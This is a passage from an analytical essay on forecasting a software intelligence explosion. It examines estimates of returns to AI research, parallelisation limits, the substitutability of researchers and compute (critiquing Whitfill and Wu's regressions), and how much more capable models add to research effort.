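The data often can't show which measure of research effort to use. An analyst could fit the Jones equation with several measures and keep the one that predicts progress best, but Erdil and colleagues find that often no measure significantly beats a model with λ = 0. If A has grown at a steady rate, a model with λ = 0 and β = 0 already fits it perfectly, so adding research effort can't improve the fit.

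The choice is then a matter of judgment, and it can change the answer severalfold. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted people who published on both computer vision and deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Few people worked on that combination in 2012. Efficiency doubled every nine months, so a ratio of 1.45 implies that the count grew by almost 90% a year. If a broader count, of everyone publishing on computer vision, grew by 20% a year, the same efficiency gains would give a ratio of 5.1.

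It is reasonable to count either deep learning researchers alone or the wider field. Most improvements presumably came from people who worked on deep learning, but they also used ideas from outside it. The same choice arises for language models. Staff at frontier companies roughly tripled each year, but those companies also learn from academics and from each other, and the number of people in the whole field has probably grown more slowly. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually cover the whole field, so dividing them by growth in one company's staff may underestimate the return to research.

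The Stockfish estimate of 0.83 uses the number of tests as its measure of effort, which is closer to experimental compute (E) than to the work of researchers (L). It may therefore be a poor guide to what would happen if AI systems supplied many more ideas to test but no more computers to test them on.

### Separating the parallel exponent from the difficulty exponent

Steady growth identifies only the ratio λ/β, but forecasts of automated research also depend on λ itself. If AI suddenly let a laboratory do ten times as much research, the growth rate of A would immediately double with λ = 0.3 (10^0.3 ≈ 2.0) and rise tenfold with λ = 1, even if the return to research were the same in both cases.

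The next table shows a laboratory whose research effort jumps tenfold overnight and then resumes its earlier growth. Without the jump, its algorithmic efficiency would have tripled each year. The return to research is 1 in both columns.

| | λ = β = 0.3 | λ = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate just after the jump, relative to before | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| Lead over the old path after 1 year | 2.3-fold | 7-fold |
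| After 2 years | 3.7-fold | 9-fold |
| After 5 years | 7.1-fold | 10-fold |
| Eventually | 10-fold | 10-fold |

Both laboratories end up ten times further ahead than they would have been. But the one with λ = 1 gets most of the benefit in the first year, while the other needs several years. A government could learn very little from λ/β alone about how much time it would have to react.

Direct evidence on λ is limited. The Stockfish estimate of 0.39 is the most precise in the survey. The medians for the four fields with a single observation are all above 1, but the 90% range for computer vision, for example, is 0.29 to 6.0. Erdil and colleagues cite Sequeira and Neves's (2020) review of many studies, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research inputs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes λ = 1 for the whole economy, and notes that λ is hard to separate from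 the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Separating the two requires a variable that changes research effort for reasons unrelated to how well research is going, just as the frost raised the price of the café's coffee beans for reasons unrelated to the café. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a variable for Stockfish and didn't find a convincing one. OpenAI's security restrictions in August 2026 were unrelated to research results, but the company moved most of the affected chips to other experiments, so total research effort changed little.

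### A ceiling on parallel research

A constant λ also implies that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, usually several times over.

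He therefore adds another variable for the technology that divides research into parts that people or AI systems can do at the same time, coordinates the work, and combines the results. Effective research effort is the smaller of the raw amount of research and the amount this technology can absorb. Anthropic's agent teams, in which several AI agents work on a project together, are one example.

Suppose a laboratory has 500 units of research effort, a ceiling of 1,000, and λ = 1 below the ceiling. A tenfold jump to 5,000 units would double effective effort and therefore the growth rate. The same doubling would occur with λ = 0.3 and no ceiling. Another tenfold jump would double the growth rate again if λ = 0.3, but would do nothing for the laboratory at its ceiling. Data from before the laboratory reached 1,000 units contain no information about the ceiling. Trammell thinks research has been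 below the ceiling for most of history, usually limited more by a shortage of researchers than by the difficulty of coordinating them.

After full automation, the outcome depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the standard model still applies.
- If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, only later.
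- If it rises just fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without causing endless acceleration.

If algorithmic efficiency has grown more slowly than research effort, Trammell's model also predicts no explosion from fixed inputs. If efficiency has grown faster, an explosion is possible, but the growth-rate ratio is no longer enough to show that one would occur.

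Trammell gives two reasons why AI research would face a ceiling. First, some steps in training runs and experiments have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more experiments at once without making each one finish sooner. Second, a million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. They could be much easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share every log, but he expects this to raise the ceiling once rather than remove it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits him with a more gradual version, in which a growing research population does the easily divided tasks first and λ declines as the remaining tasks get harder to divide.

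He also lists ways automation could speed up research without adding researchers. AI systems could become more intelligent, stay with one company instead of leaving to found competitors, and eventually think in more varied ways than a human team. The ceiling limits the benefit of adding researchers, so it matters less if progress turns out to come mainly from their quality.

Trammell's proposed experiment would help measure both λ and the ceiling. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. All the groups would start from the same algorithms, which would make it easier to separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. Large groups would still use up the easy improvements sooner, so the period would have to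 be short. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how much the ceiling can rise. But a small training problem may be easier to divide than frontier research, so the results might overstate how well research parallelises.

### Splitting the credit between researchers and compute

So far we have treated research effort as a single quantity. To forecast the effects of automation, we need to know what happens when labour grows and compute stays fixed. Historically both have grown, so the forecast depends on how much of past progress the analyst attributes to each.

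Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and a commenter called Deep worked through this problem in an online exchange. Greenblatt estimated that compute for AI research grew fourfold a year and that labour, adjusted for declining quality, grew twofold. He reduced the labour figure to 1.6-fold (2^0.7) because people working in parallel get in each other's way. He put algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year.

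He based the split between compute and labour on guesses and a few poll questions, which suggested that researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Since 10^0.4 ≈ 2.5, he gave compute an exponent of 0.4 and labour the remaining 0.6.

In his first calculation, he divided yearly growth factors. Research effort grew by a factor of 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 = 2.3, and 3.5 ÷ 2.3 = 1.5. He multiplied this by 2^0.6, the effect of doubling labour, and got 2.3. Because this was more than 2, it seemed that doubling AI labour would more than double progress and so lead to acceleration.

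Deep pointed out that the result depends on the length of the period. With growth factors for six months instead of a year, the same steps give about 1.9, which is below 2 and reverses the conclusion. Growth rates don't have this problem, because their ratio is the same over any period. The corrected calculation is:

1. Research effort grows at 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.84 a year.
2. Algorithmic efficiency grows at ln 3.5 = 1.25 a year.
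3. The return to research is 1.25 ÷ 0.84 = 1.5.
4. With compute fixed, a 1% rise in labour raises research effort by only 0.6%, so the return to labour alone is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

Greenblatt accepted the correction. If each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds 1% to AI labour, progress in a fully automated laboratory would slow down, but only just. With algorithmic progress of fourfold a year, the return to research would be 0.99. Greenblatt then suggested that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency may be worth about four times as much labour, because better algorithms also make AI systems more capable. That would raise a return of 0.9 to 1.8.

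The exponent of 0.4 is the least well-supported number. This table repeats steps 1 to 4 with other exponents, and the historical growth rates fit every row equally well.

| Exponent on compute | Slowdown with a tenth of the compute | Return to research | Return to labour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 1.92 | 1.53 |
| **0.4** | **2.5 times** | **1.50** | **0.90** |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times | 1.23 | 0.49 |
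| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 1.04 | 0.21 |

The return to labour alone passes 1 when the exponent on compute is about 0.36. That exponent corresponds to a slowdown of 2.3 times instead of 2.5, a difference too small to measure reliably by polling researchers.

Cost shares, another basis for choosing the exponent, suggest a higher value. In the accounts of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, researchers' pay was at most 41% of the total for pay and research compute. Using that share as the exponent on labour gives a return to labour alone of about 0.5. Whitfill and Wu's alternative, measuring experimental compute relative to the size of the latest model, has the opposite effect. If training compute also grew fourfold a year, the number of near-frontier experiments didn't grow, and labour must have produced all of the progress. With Greenblatt's exponents, the return to labour alone would then be 2.7.

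Estimates also need to treat the penalty for working in parallel consistently. Greenblatt's 1.6-fold figure measures labour as if the same researchers worked faster. If better algorithms instead let a laboratory run more AI researchers at the same speed, the exponent of 0.7 applies to them as well, and 0.9 falls to 0.63 (0.9 × 0.7).

Some of the survey's case studies have the same problem, though less visibly. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because faster computers let researchers explore more complex ideas. Measuring research input by the number of authors attributes to them any progress that came from faster computers. The estimates above 1 for computer vision and SAT solvers may therefore overstate how much progress extra researchers could make on today's chips.

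Greenblatt and Deep's calculation also keeps the exponent on compute at 0.4 no matter how much AI labour a laboratory adds. This is correct only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is exactly 1.

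## Whether researchers and compute can replace each other

If the exponents on compute and labour always stay at 0.4 and 0.6, researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. A laboratory that lost 99.9% of its compute could keep its old pace by employing 100 times as many researchers. Hardly anyone believes this, because researchers eventually have to run experiments to find out whether their ideas work. But nobody knows how much compute a laboratory could replace with researchers before hiring more of them stopped helping.

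### The constant-elasticity production function

Economists describe such limits with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With experimental compute E and labour L, which can include AI labour, research effort is:

R = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which a cost-minimising lab raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. The weight a equals compute's current share of costs if both inputs are measured relative to today's amounts. When σ = 1, the formula becomes the fixed-exponent version, E^a × L^(1−a), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

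Suppose labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero and research effort never rises above E × a^(1/ρ). If σ is 1 or more, research effort has no upper limit. The table shows the factor by which research effort grows when compute starts with half of the budget.

| Increase in labour, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
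|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The second column matches a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which estimates that an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make algorithms improve about 30 times faster. At that speed, a decade of progress at today's pace would take four months. A σ below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but still allows a very large temporary one.

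The ceiling depends heavily on compute's weight, though. If compute has two-thirds of the budget instead of half, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6. With a parallel exponent (λ) of 0.5, a 32-fold rise in effort would speed up progress only 5.7-fold.

### Three conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu ask what happens after full automation, with all compute fixed and the number of AI researchers proportional to algorithmic efficiency (A). An explosion then requires:

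- β < 0, if σ is below 1
- (1 − a) × λ/β > 1, if σ is exactly 1
- λ/β > 1, if σ is above 1

When σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve (a negative β). But then a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

When σ is 1, the test uses the return to labour alone, as in Greenblatt and Deep's calculation. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that OpenAI's annual log growth since late 2022 has been 1.3 in compute, 0.85 in staff and 1.1 in algorithmic efficiency. They give compute two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third. The return to research is then 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85), or about 0.95, and labour's third of it is 0.32. Their estimates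 from counts of research papers have central values above 1, but these also fall below 1 when multiplied by labour's one-third share.

The sharp break at σ = 1 matters little in practice unless σ is well below 1. At σ = 0.95, with equal cost shares, the ceiling on research effort is about 500,000 times today's level, and the model would fail for some other reason long before a laboratory reached it.

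A more serious objection is that better algorithms may also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling A lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs double. Under constant returns, research effort then doubles too, whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again λ/β > 1.

This escape requires training and inference efficiency to rise together, which isn't guaranteed, because experiments consist largely of training and AI researchers run on inference. If σ is below 1 and experiments get cheaper more slowly than AI labour does, experiments limit the rate of progress. The escape also fails if researchers must always test ideas on models close to the frontier and the laboratory uses every efficiency gain to make its frontier models more capable. The laboratory could keep experimenting on models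 of a fixed capability as they got cheaper, but what it learned might not apply to larger models.

Tadepalli's σ concerns research tasks, and he leaves experimental compute out of his conditions for an explosion, although he accepts that it could be a strong complement to research labour. AI could therefore automate every task quickly enough to meet his conditions and still have to wait for experiments.

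### Two estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu's paper is the only attempt so far to estimate σ from the behaviour of frontier AI companies. It relies on the same cost-minimisation argument that links cost shares to elasticities. With w for the cost of a researcher and r for the price of compute, the cheapest mix under the CES formula satisfies:

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute and a laboratory responds by quadrupling its compute per researcher, σ is 2. If it only doubles compute per researcher, σ is 1 and the shares of its budget spent on researchers and compute stay the same. An analyst can therefore estimate σ as the slope in a regression of compute per researcher on relative prices, without measuring algorithmic progress.

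The data cover DeepMind for 2014–2024, OpenAI for 2016–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024 and DeepSeek for 2023–2024. These spans add up to 25 firm-years, but the reported count for the main regressions is 27. Few of the variables come directly from company records.

| Variable | How Whitfill and Wu built it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour (L) | Headcounts from PitchBook, a provider of company data | Includes staff who do no research |
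| Training compute (T) | Sum of Epoch AI's estimates for each company's notable models in a year | Years without a major release repeat the previous year's figure |
| Research compute (E) | One-third of training compute | The ratio comes from one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 |
| Cost of a researcher (w) | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job postings and salary sites | Guesswork for most of the smaller companies' years |
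| Price of compute (r) | Rental price per operation at the company's cloud provider | The mix of chips is a guess |

The one-third ratio is hard to reconcile with Josh You's estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, which would make experimental compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it. For OpenAI, the method implies research compute worth about $30 million, whereas leaked documents showed $1 billion for 2024. A constant error of any size would not bias the slope, because the regression's constant would absorb it, but an error that changed over time would bias the slope if it was correlated with relative prices.

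This regression gives an estimate of σ = 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee rose so much that compute's share of the budget grew. On this evidence, a laboratory could replace compute with labour quite easily.

Whitfill and Wu's alternative model, which counts near-frontier experiments instead of operations, puts x × E/T in place of E in the CES formula. Here x allows for learning from smaller runs. If researchers can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. Repeating the derivation gives:

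ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) × ln T + constant

When they add training compute to the regression in this way, the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, labour and frontier-scale experiments are perfect complements, so extra researchers without extra experiments would achieve nothing. The intuition is that training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a frontier-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages.

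The table gives the main estimates and the checks on them, with standard errors in brackets.

| Version | Firm-years | σ with compute as the input | σ with frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
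| Adjusted price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate changes in relative prices | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The standard errors are probably too small. Whitfill and Wu cluster them by company, a method that works badly with only four clusters. When they also simulate their uncertainty about the data, the standard errors for the main estimates rise to 0.66 and 0.42.

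The paper describes the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but the adjusted estimate of σ, 0.89, is below 1, while the main estimate is far above it. The adjustment seems to account for better algorithms making compute more productive, since letting efficiency double every eight months gives the same 0.89. If so, it may make only half of the needed correction. Better algorithms lower the price of useful compute and also increase the quantity a laboratory has, but the paper's note mentions only prices. Adjusting the quantity as well would raise the estimate by the fraction of the change in relative prices that comes from algorithms. That fraction is probably more than half, given such fast algorithmic progress, so the fully corrected σ would again be well above 1.

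### Training compute on both sides of the regression

The second result has a deeper problem, because research compute is assumed to be one-third of training compute. Substituting this assumption into the equation for frontier experiments shows what is left to estimate.

1. With E = T/3, the left-hand side, ln(E/L), becomes ln T − ln L − ln 3.
2. The right-hand side contains (1 − σ) × ln T. Subtracting ln T from both sides leaves −ln L on the left and −σ × ln T on the right.
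3. Changing the signs gives ln L = σ × ln(rT/w) + constant.

Experimental compute no longer appears in the equation. The term rT/w is the cost of a year's final training runs divided by a researcher's pay. The only remaining evidence about σ is how headcount changed as training runs became more expensive, which on its own can't show whether researchers can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu partly concede this in a footnote, saying that they essentially assume a constant number of frontier experiments and that the estimate could be badly wrong.

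A σ of zero doesn't fit these data either. It would mean that researchers and compute are perfect complements, so a laboratory would employ a fixed number of people per experiment, whatever the prices. If the number of experiments didn't change, headcount shouldn't have either. But in Whitfill and Wu's figures, headcount at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year over 2022–2024.

The regression could still produce an estimate near zero because it didn't constrain the coefficients to fit the model. The model requires the coefficient on relative prices to be σ and the coefficient on log training compute to be 1 − σ, so they must sum to 1. Whitfill and Wu estimate them separately and report only the first. If the first is −0.10, the second should be 1.10, and headcount should have fallen by 0.1% for every 1% rise in the relative cost of training. Headcount and the relative cost of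 training both rose, so the coefficients very probably don't sum to 1, though checking this requires Whitfill and Wu's data.

Without the restriction, the published figure means only that a 10% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with about a 1% rise in headcount. This compares years with the same training compute and allows for lasting differences between companies. The model explains 98% of the variation, but this isn't reassuring because training compute is on both sides of the equation.

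It also weakens an argument against the first estimate. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute as a control shouldn't change the coefficient on relative prices, and it changed enormously. But the left-hand side of the regression is built from training compute, so any error in measuring it enters both sides and can shift the price coefficient even if the first model is correct.

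It may still be true that researchers need near-frontier experiments, as the second model assumes, and that σ is close to zero. Testing this requires data on experimental compute that aren't derived from training compute, covering several years and preferably several companies.

### Substitution and biased technical change

Better data on experimental compute would not be enough to estimate σ, because the analyst must also separate σ from biased technical change, which raises the productivity of one input more than that of another. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved that time series of inputs, prices and output cannot separate the two unless the analyst restricts how technology can change.

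To see why, let B be the amount of research that a unit of compute contributes relative to a unit of labour, apart from any change in their quantities. The equation for the cheapest mix becomes:

ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) × ln B + constant

Nobody records B, so the table shows the σ that exactly fits a hypothetical year under three assumptions about B. In that year, headcount doubles, research and training compute both grow 4.5-fold, and researchers become 50% more expensive relative to compute. Compute per researcher therefore rises 2.25-fold.

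| Assumption | Change in B | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| The productivity of compute relative to labour is constant | None | 2.0 |
| Better algorithms let researchers learn more from each operation | Triples | 1.3 |
| Experiments must grow as fast as training runs | Falls 4.5-fold | 0.63 |

All three rows fit perfectly, and ten identical years would not show which is right. Whitfill and Wu's two models correspond to the first and third rows. Each model assumes something different about B before the regression is run, so the gap between 2.58 and −0.10 is less surprising than it looks.

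One could assume that B changes at a steady rate. Years in which relative prices rose unusually fast could then identify σ, if laboratories promptly adjusted their mix of researchers and compute. But the 27 observations, many of them imputed or copied from the previous year, contain little usable variation of this kind. Comparing companies that use the same technology but face different prices could also identify σ, but the regressions remove lasting differences between companies and so rely on changes within each company over time.

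Whitfill and Wu use local wages to address a different problem. A breakthrough that makes researchers more productive could raise both their pay and their use of compute, which would look like substitution. Wages for skilled workers in the surrounding area are less likely to respond to such a breakthrough. But local wages tend to rise over the years, along with anything else that changes steadily in AI, so they can't be used to separate σ from a trend in B.

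Some evidence counts against combining a low σ with a constant B. If σ were 0.5 and B were constant, a 1,000-fold rise in compute per researcher would reduce the ratio of compute's cost share to labour's 1,000-fold. But at the companies with published accounts, compute still makes up more than half of the combined spending on pay and research compute. A low σ is therefore much more plausible if experiments have also had to grow, as in the third row.

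### Evidence from computer vision and factories

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, used published research instead of company budgets. They collected deep learning models for two tasks, recognising what an image contains and locating objects within it. For each model, they recorded the compute used and the improvement over the baseline models of the time. They estimated each team's quality with a neural network trained to predict citations and journal rankings from the authors' records.

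Across 136 models, 1% more compute was associated with 0.15–0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital with 0.28–0.30% faster progress. Depending on the task and the details of the regression, this implies that a cost-minimising research group should spend between 29% and 44% of its budget on compute. That is far above the share that American science usually spends on equipment, but below the compute share in the AI companies' accounts.

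These calculations assume σ = 1. Besiroglu and colleagues test this assumption by adding the squared difference between log human capital and log compute to the regression. The extra term should have no effect if σ is 1, but if σ is below 1, teams with a lopsided mix of human capital and compute should do worse than the original equation predicts. The resulting estimates of σ cluster tightly around 1, and are slightly above it for the task with the most data.

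One advantage of the study over Whitfill and Wu's is that it compares models from around the same time, so technical change that affected every team equally cannot be mistaken for substitution. But it measures only the compute that went into the published model, not the compute used in the experiments that led to it. A team can score higher by training a larger network without having a better idea, so the result may describe how well talent substitutes for training compute (T) in reaching a given accuracy. The data also stop in 2021. Human capital has no natural unit, so the estimate depends on how the neural network happened to scale it.

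Before there were any estimates for AI, forecasters borrowed them from other industries. Forethought quotes a post in which Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate for AI research and turned to the rest of the economy, where elasticities of substitution below 1 are common. The usual source is Oberfield and Raval's work on American manufacturing. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on labour markets in developing countries, gives their range as 0.5–0.7 and warns that it concerns traditional capital, not AI. If those values did apply to AI research, and compute made up half the budget, unlimited AI labour would raise research effort at most two- to fivefold.

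There are good reasons not to apply factory estimates of σ to AI research. A stamping press makes about the same number of panels however clever its operator is, while a better researcher can learn the same thing from a smaller experiment, or notice a bug before wasting a week of compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, based on interviews with AI researchers, lists better experimental design, fewer subtle bugs and faster analysis among the possible gains. Factories also provide little evidence about extreme ratios, because their capital per worker varies far less than the ratio of AI labour to chips might after full automation, and σ may not be constant over such a range.

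But the true value could also be lower than in manufacturing. The same interviews did not settle whether many small experiments can replace a large one, because some algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale. A factory short of one kind of machine can often buy another kind instead, but a researcher may be able to learn how a method behaves in a frontier training run only by doing something close to one.

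### Trials and surveys

Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and suggest three ways companies could get better evidence. The most direct is to give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. A team's resources would then not depend on how promising its work looked, and because all teams would have the same technology, biased technical change would no longer be a problem.

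Such a trial would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with (A) twice the researchers, (B) twice the compute, or (C) both.

Under the CES formula, σ is 1 if the speed-ups from A and B multiply to exactly the speed-up from C. If the product is smaller, σ is below 1 and the inputs are complements. If it is larger, σ is above 1 and they are substitutes. Suppose a manager answers 1.3, 1.4 and 1.8. The product of the first two is 1.82, which points to a σ slightly above 1. If she had said 1.25 instead of 1.3, the product would be 1.75 and σ would be below 1.

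Doubling an input reveals little about σ. With equal cost shares and λ = 1, twice the researchers would speed up progress by 33% if σ is 0.5, 40% if it is 0.83, 41% if it is 1, and 47% if it is 2.58. No manager could tell 40% from 41%, although research effort has a ceiling if σ is 0.83 and none if it is 1. Asking managers about ten times the researchers would separate the cases better, since progress would be 2.8 times as fast if σ is 0.83, 3.2 times if it is 1, and 4.6 times if it is 2.58, but few managers have experienced such a change. Randomised trials face the same trade-off, because they would need large differences between teams to estimate σ precisely.

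Existing surveys address a slightly different question. An interview on the AI research site AIhub describes a survey in which researchers named talent as the main factor in their most successful projects. They had to change their plans more often for lack of talent or data than for lack of compute. This suggests that labour has a high elasticity at the current mix of inputs. But the survey doesn't show how quickly that elasticity would fall if talent became abundant, which is what σ determines.

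Ho and Whitfill also propose randomly assigning compute budgets to individual researchers, and add a second experiment in which researchers would develop algorithms in small training runs and test whether they still work in large ones. If the algorithms usually do, compute is less of a bottleneck than the frontier-experiments model implies. But a convincing test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, which only a few companies have.

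Nobody appears to have published results from any of the three designs. Whitfill and Wu wrote in August 2025 that they planned randomised trials, and Cunningham and colleagues still listed such data as missing in September 2026.

Even a successful trial might underestimate σ, because teams need time to adapt. Researchers who lose most of their compute for a month will probably keep using the same methods and get less done. After two years, they might have learned to design smaller experiments or moved to problems that need fewer chips. Using AI labour makes long trials cheaper, but it also changes what the trial measures. If today's AI systems are better at writing code than at choosing which experiments to run, extra AI labour would produce more experiments to run but do little to reduce the number needed.

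## How much more capable AI adds to research effort

The remaining factor in the feedback strength, the elasticity of research effort (R) to capability (C), has the least evidence behind it. METR calls the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress the model's most uncertain relationship. Many studies measure how much AI helps people at work, but hardly any compare a more capable model with a less capable one, which is what estimating this elasticity requires.

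### The threshold of 0.15

Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how large the elasticity must be for acceleration to sustain itself. They use a return to research of 1 and a slope of 6.5 between the ECI and the logarithm of compute, so 1 × elasticity × 6.5 must be above 1. The elasticity must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154, which they round to 0.15. Their elasticity is the amount that one ECI point adds to the natural logarithm of research effort, so a value of 0.154 means that each point raises research effort by about 17%.

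Raising a model's ECI score by one point requires a 17% gain in algorithmic efficiency. At a return of 1, a laboratory then needs 17% more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Progress speeds up if using the more capable model adds more than 17% on its own. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 17% more productive to reach that threshold.

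For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside the coding agent Claude Code, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI added little to productivity at the start. By spring 2026, staff at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain. Dividing ln 4 by 16 gives 0.087 per point, which implies a feedback strength of 0.56. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have required a twelvefold gain in research productivity.

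The starting and end points are both rough. If AI was already making staff 1.3 times as productive in early 2025, the gain since then is 3.1-fold and the elasticity is 0.07. The staff rated Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the 16 points don't quite match the fourfold gain.

Even if the fourfold gain is real, the average of 0.09 is also weak evidence about the elasticity today, because the elasticity may have risen over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think it is increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole gain had come with the last eight points, the elasticity would have been zero over the first eight and 0.17 over the last eight, which is above the threshold.

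### Why 0.09 is probably too high

The fourfold figure comes from people's estimates of their own productivity, which the trials below show are poor. It also covers only research labour. At Anthropic in 2025, researchers' pay was at most 41% of total spending on their pay and research compute. If labour has a weight of 41% and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by a factor of 4^0.41, or 1.8. That is 0.036 per ECI point. With the same weight, staff would have had to become about 400 times as productive over the 16 points to reach the threshold.

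The correction would be larger if labour and experimental compute were complements. It would be smaller if more capable AI also designed experiments that need fewer chips, because the gain would then extend beyond labour.

Even within labour, speeding up one task speeds up the whole job by less. Anthropic reported that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of that code has become the constraint. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and starts writing it eight times faster. If the other half of her work takes as long as before, she finishes the whole job only about 1.8 times faster.

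A third problem is that an elasticity holds other inputs fixed, but laboratories ran far more inference as the models improved (the 100-fold increase OpenAI stated is the extreme case). Some of the gain that staff reported came from running more AI, which the growth model counts as more inference compute (K), rather than from each unit of AI being better.

### From inference spending to the elasticity

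A different route avoids asking anyone about productivity. It starts from the number of effective AI researchers, N, which Cunningham and colleagues write as:

N = K × C^γ

The quality exponent γ measures how much a rise in capability is worth compared with running more copies.

1. A 1% rise in capability raises N by γ per cent, with inference compute fixed.
2. A laboratory buys AI researchers by paying for inference. If it minimises costs, a 1% rise in N therefore raises research effort by inference's share of research spending, S_K.
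3. The elasticity of research effort to capability is the product, γ × S_K.

Cunningham and colleagues put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 report by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson on trading training compute for inference compute. One extra ECI point would be equivalent to 16% more copies at the low end of that range and 35% more at the high end. The feedback strength in the table is γ × S_K times the slope of 6.5, again assuming a return to research of 1.

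| Inference's share of research spending | Feedback strength if γ = 0.15 | Feedback strength if γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 75% | 0.73 | 1.46 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 1.95 |

At the top of the range for γ, inference has to take about half of research spending (0.154 ÷ 0.3 = 51%). At the bottom, a laboratory could spend its entire budget on inference and still fall just short. Even half is demanding, because a laboratory that kept spending the other half on experiments would have nothing left for human researchers.

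If inference is 5% of research spending, the elasticity is 0.008 to 0.015, far below 0.09. With γ = 0.3, an elasticity of 0.09 would require inference to have averaged 29% of research spending since early 2025, when coding agents had only just appeared. So the fourfold gain is exaggerated, γ is too low, laboratories have been slow to move money into inference as it became more useful, or some combination of these is true.

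I wouldn't put much weight on γ in particular.

 

Cunningham and colleagues warn that their estimate is out of date, and that they obtained it by dividing figures from two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. The 2023 report also came before reasoning models, which changed how much a system can gain from extra inference. A single exponent also implies that enough copies of a weak model can always match a strong one, an assumption Tadepalli rejected with his example of first-year students. No number of copies is enough for a task the weak model can't do at all, and once both models can do a task, the stronger one may add little. The right γ probably depends on which research tasks models are just becoming able to do.

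Under the formula, the elasticity could rise even if γ doesn't change. If better models lead laboratories to shift their budgets towards inference, S_K rises, and each further gain in capability adds more to research effort than the last.

### Randomised trials of AI tools

The best-known direct evidence is a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on codebases they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* reports that they took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. On average, they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

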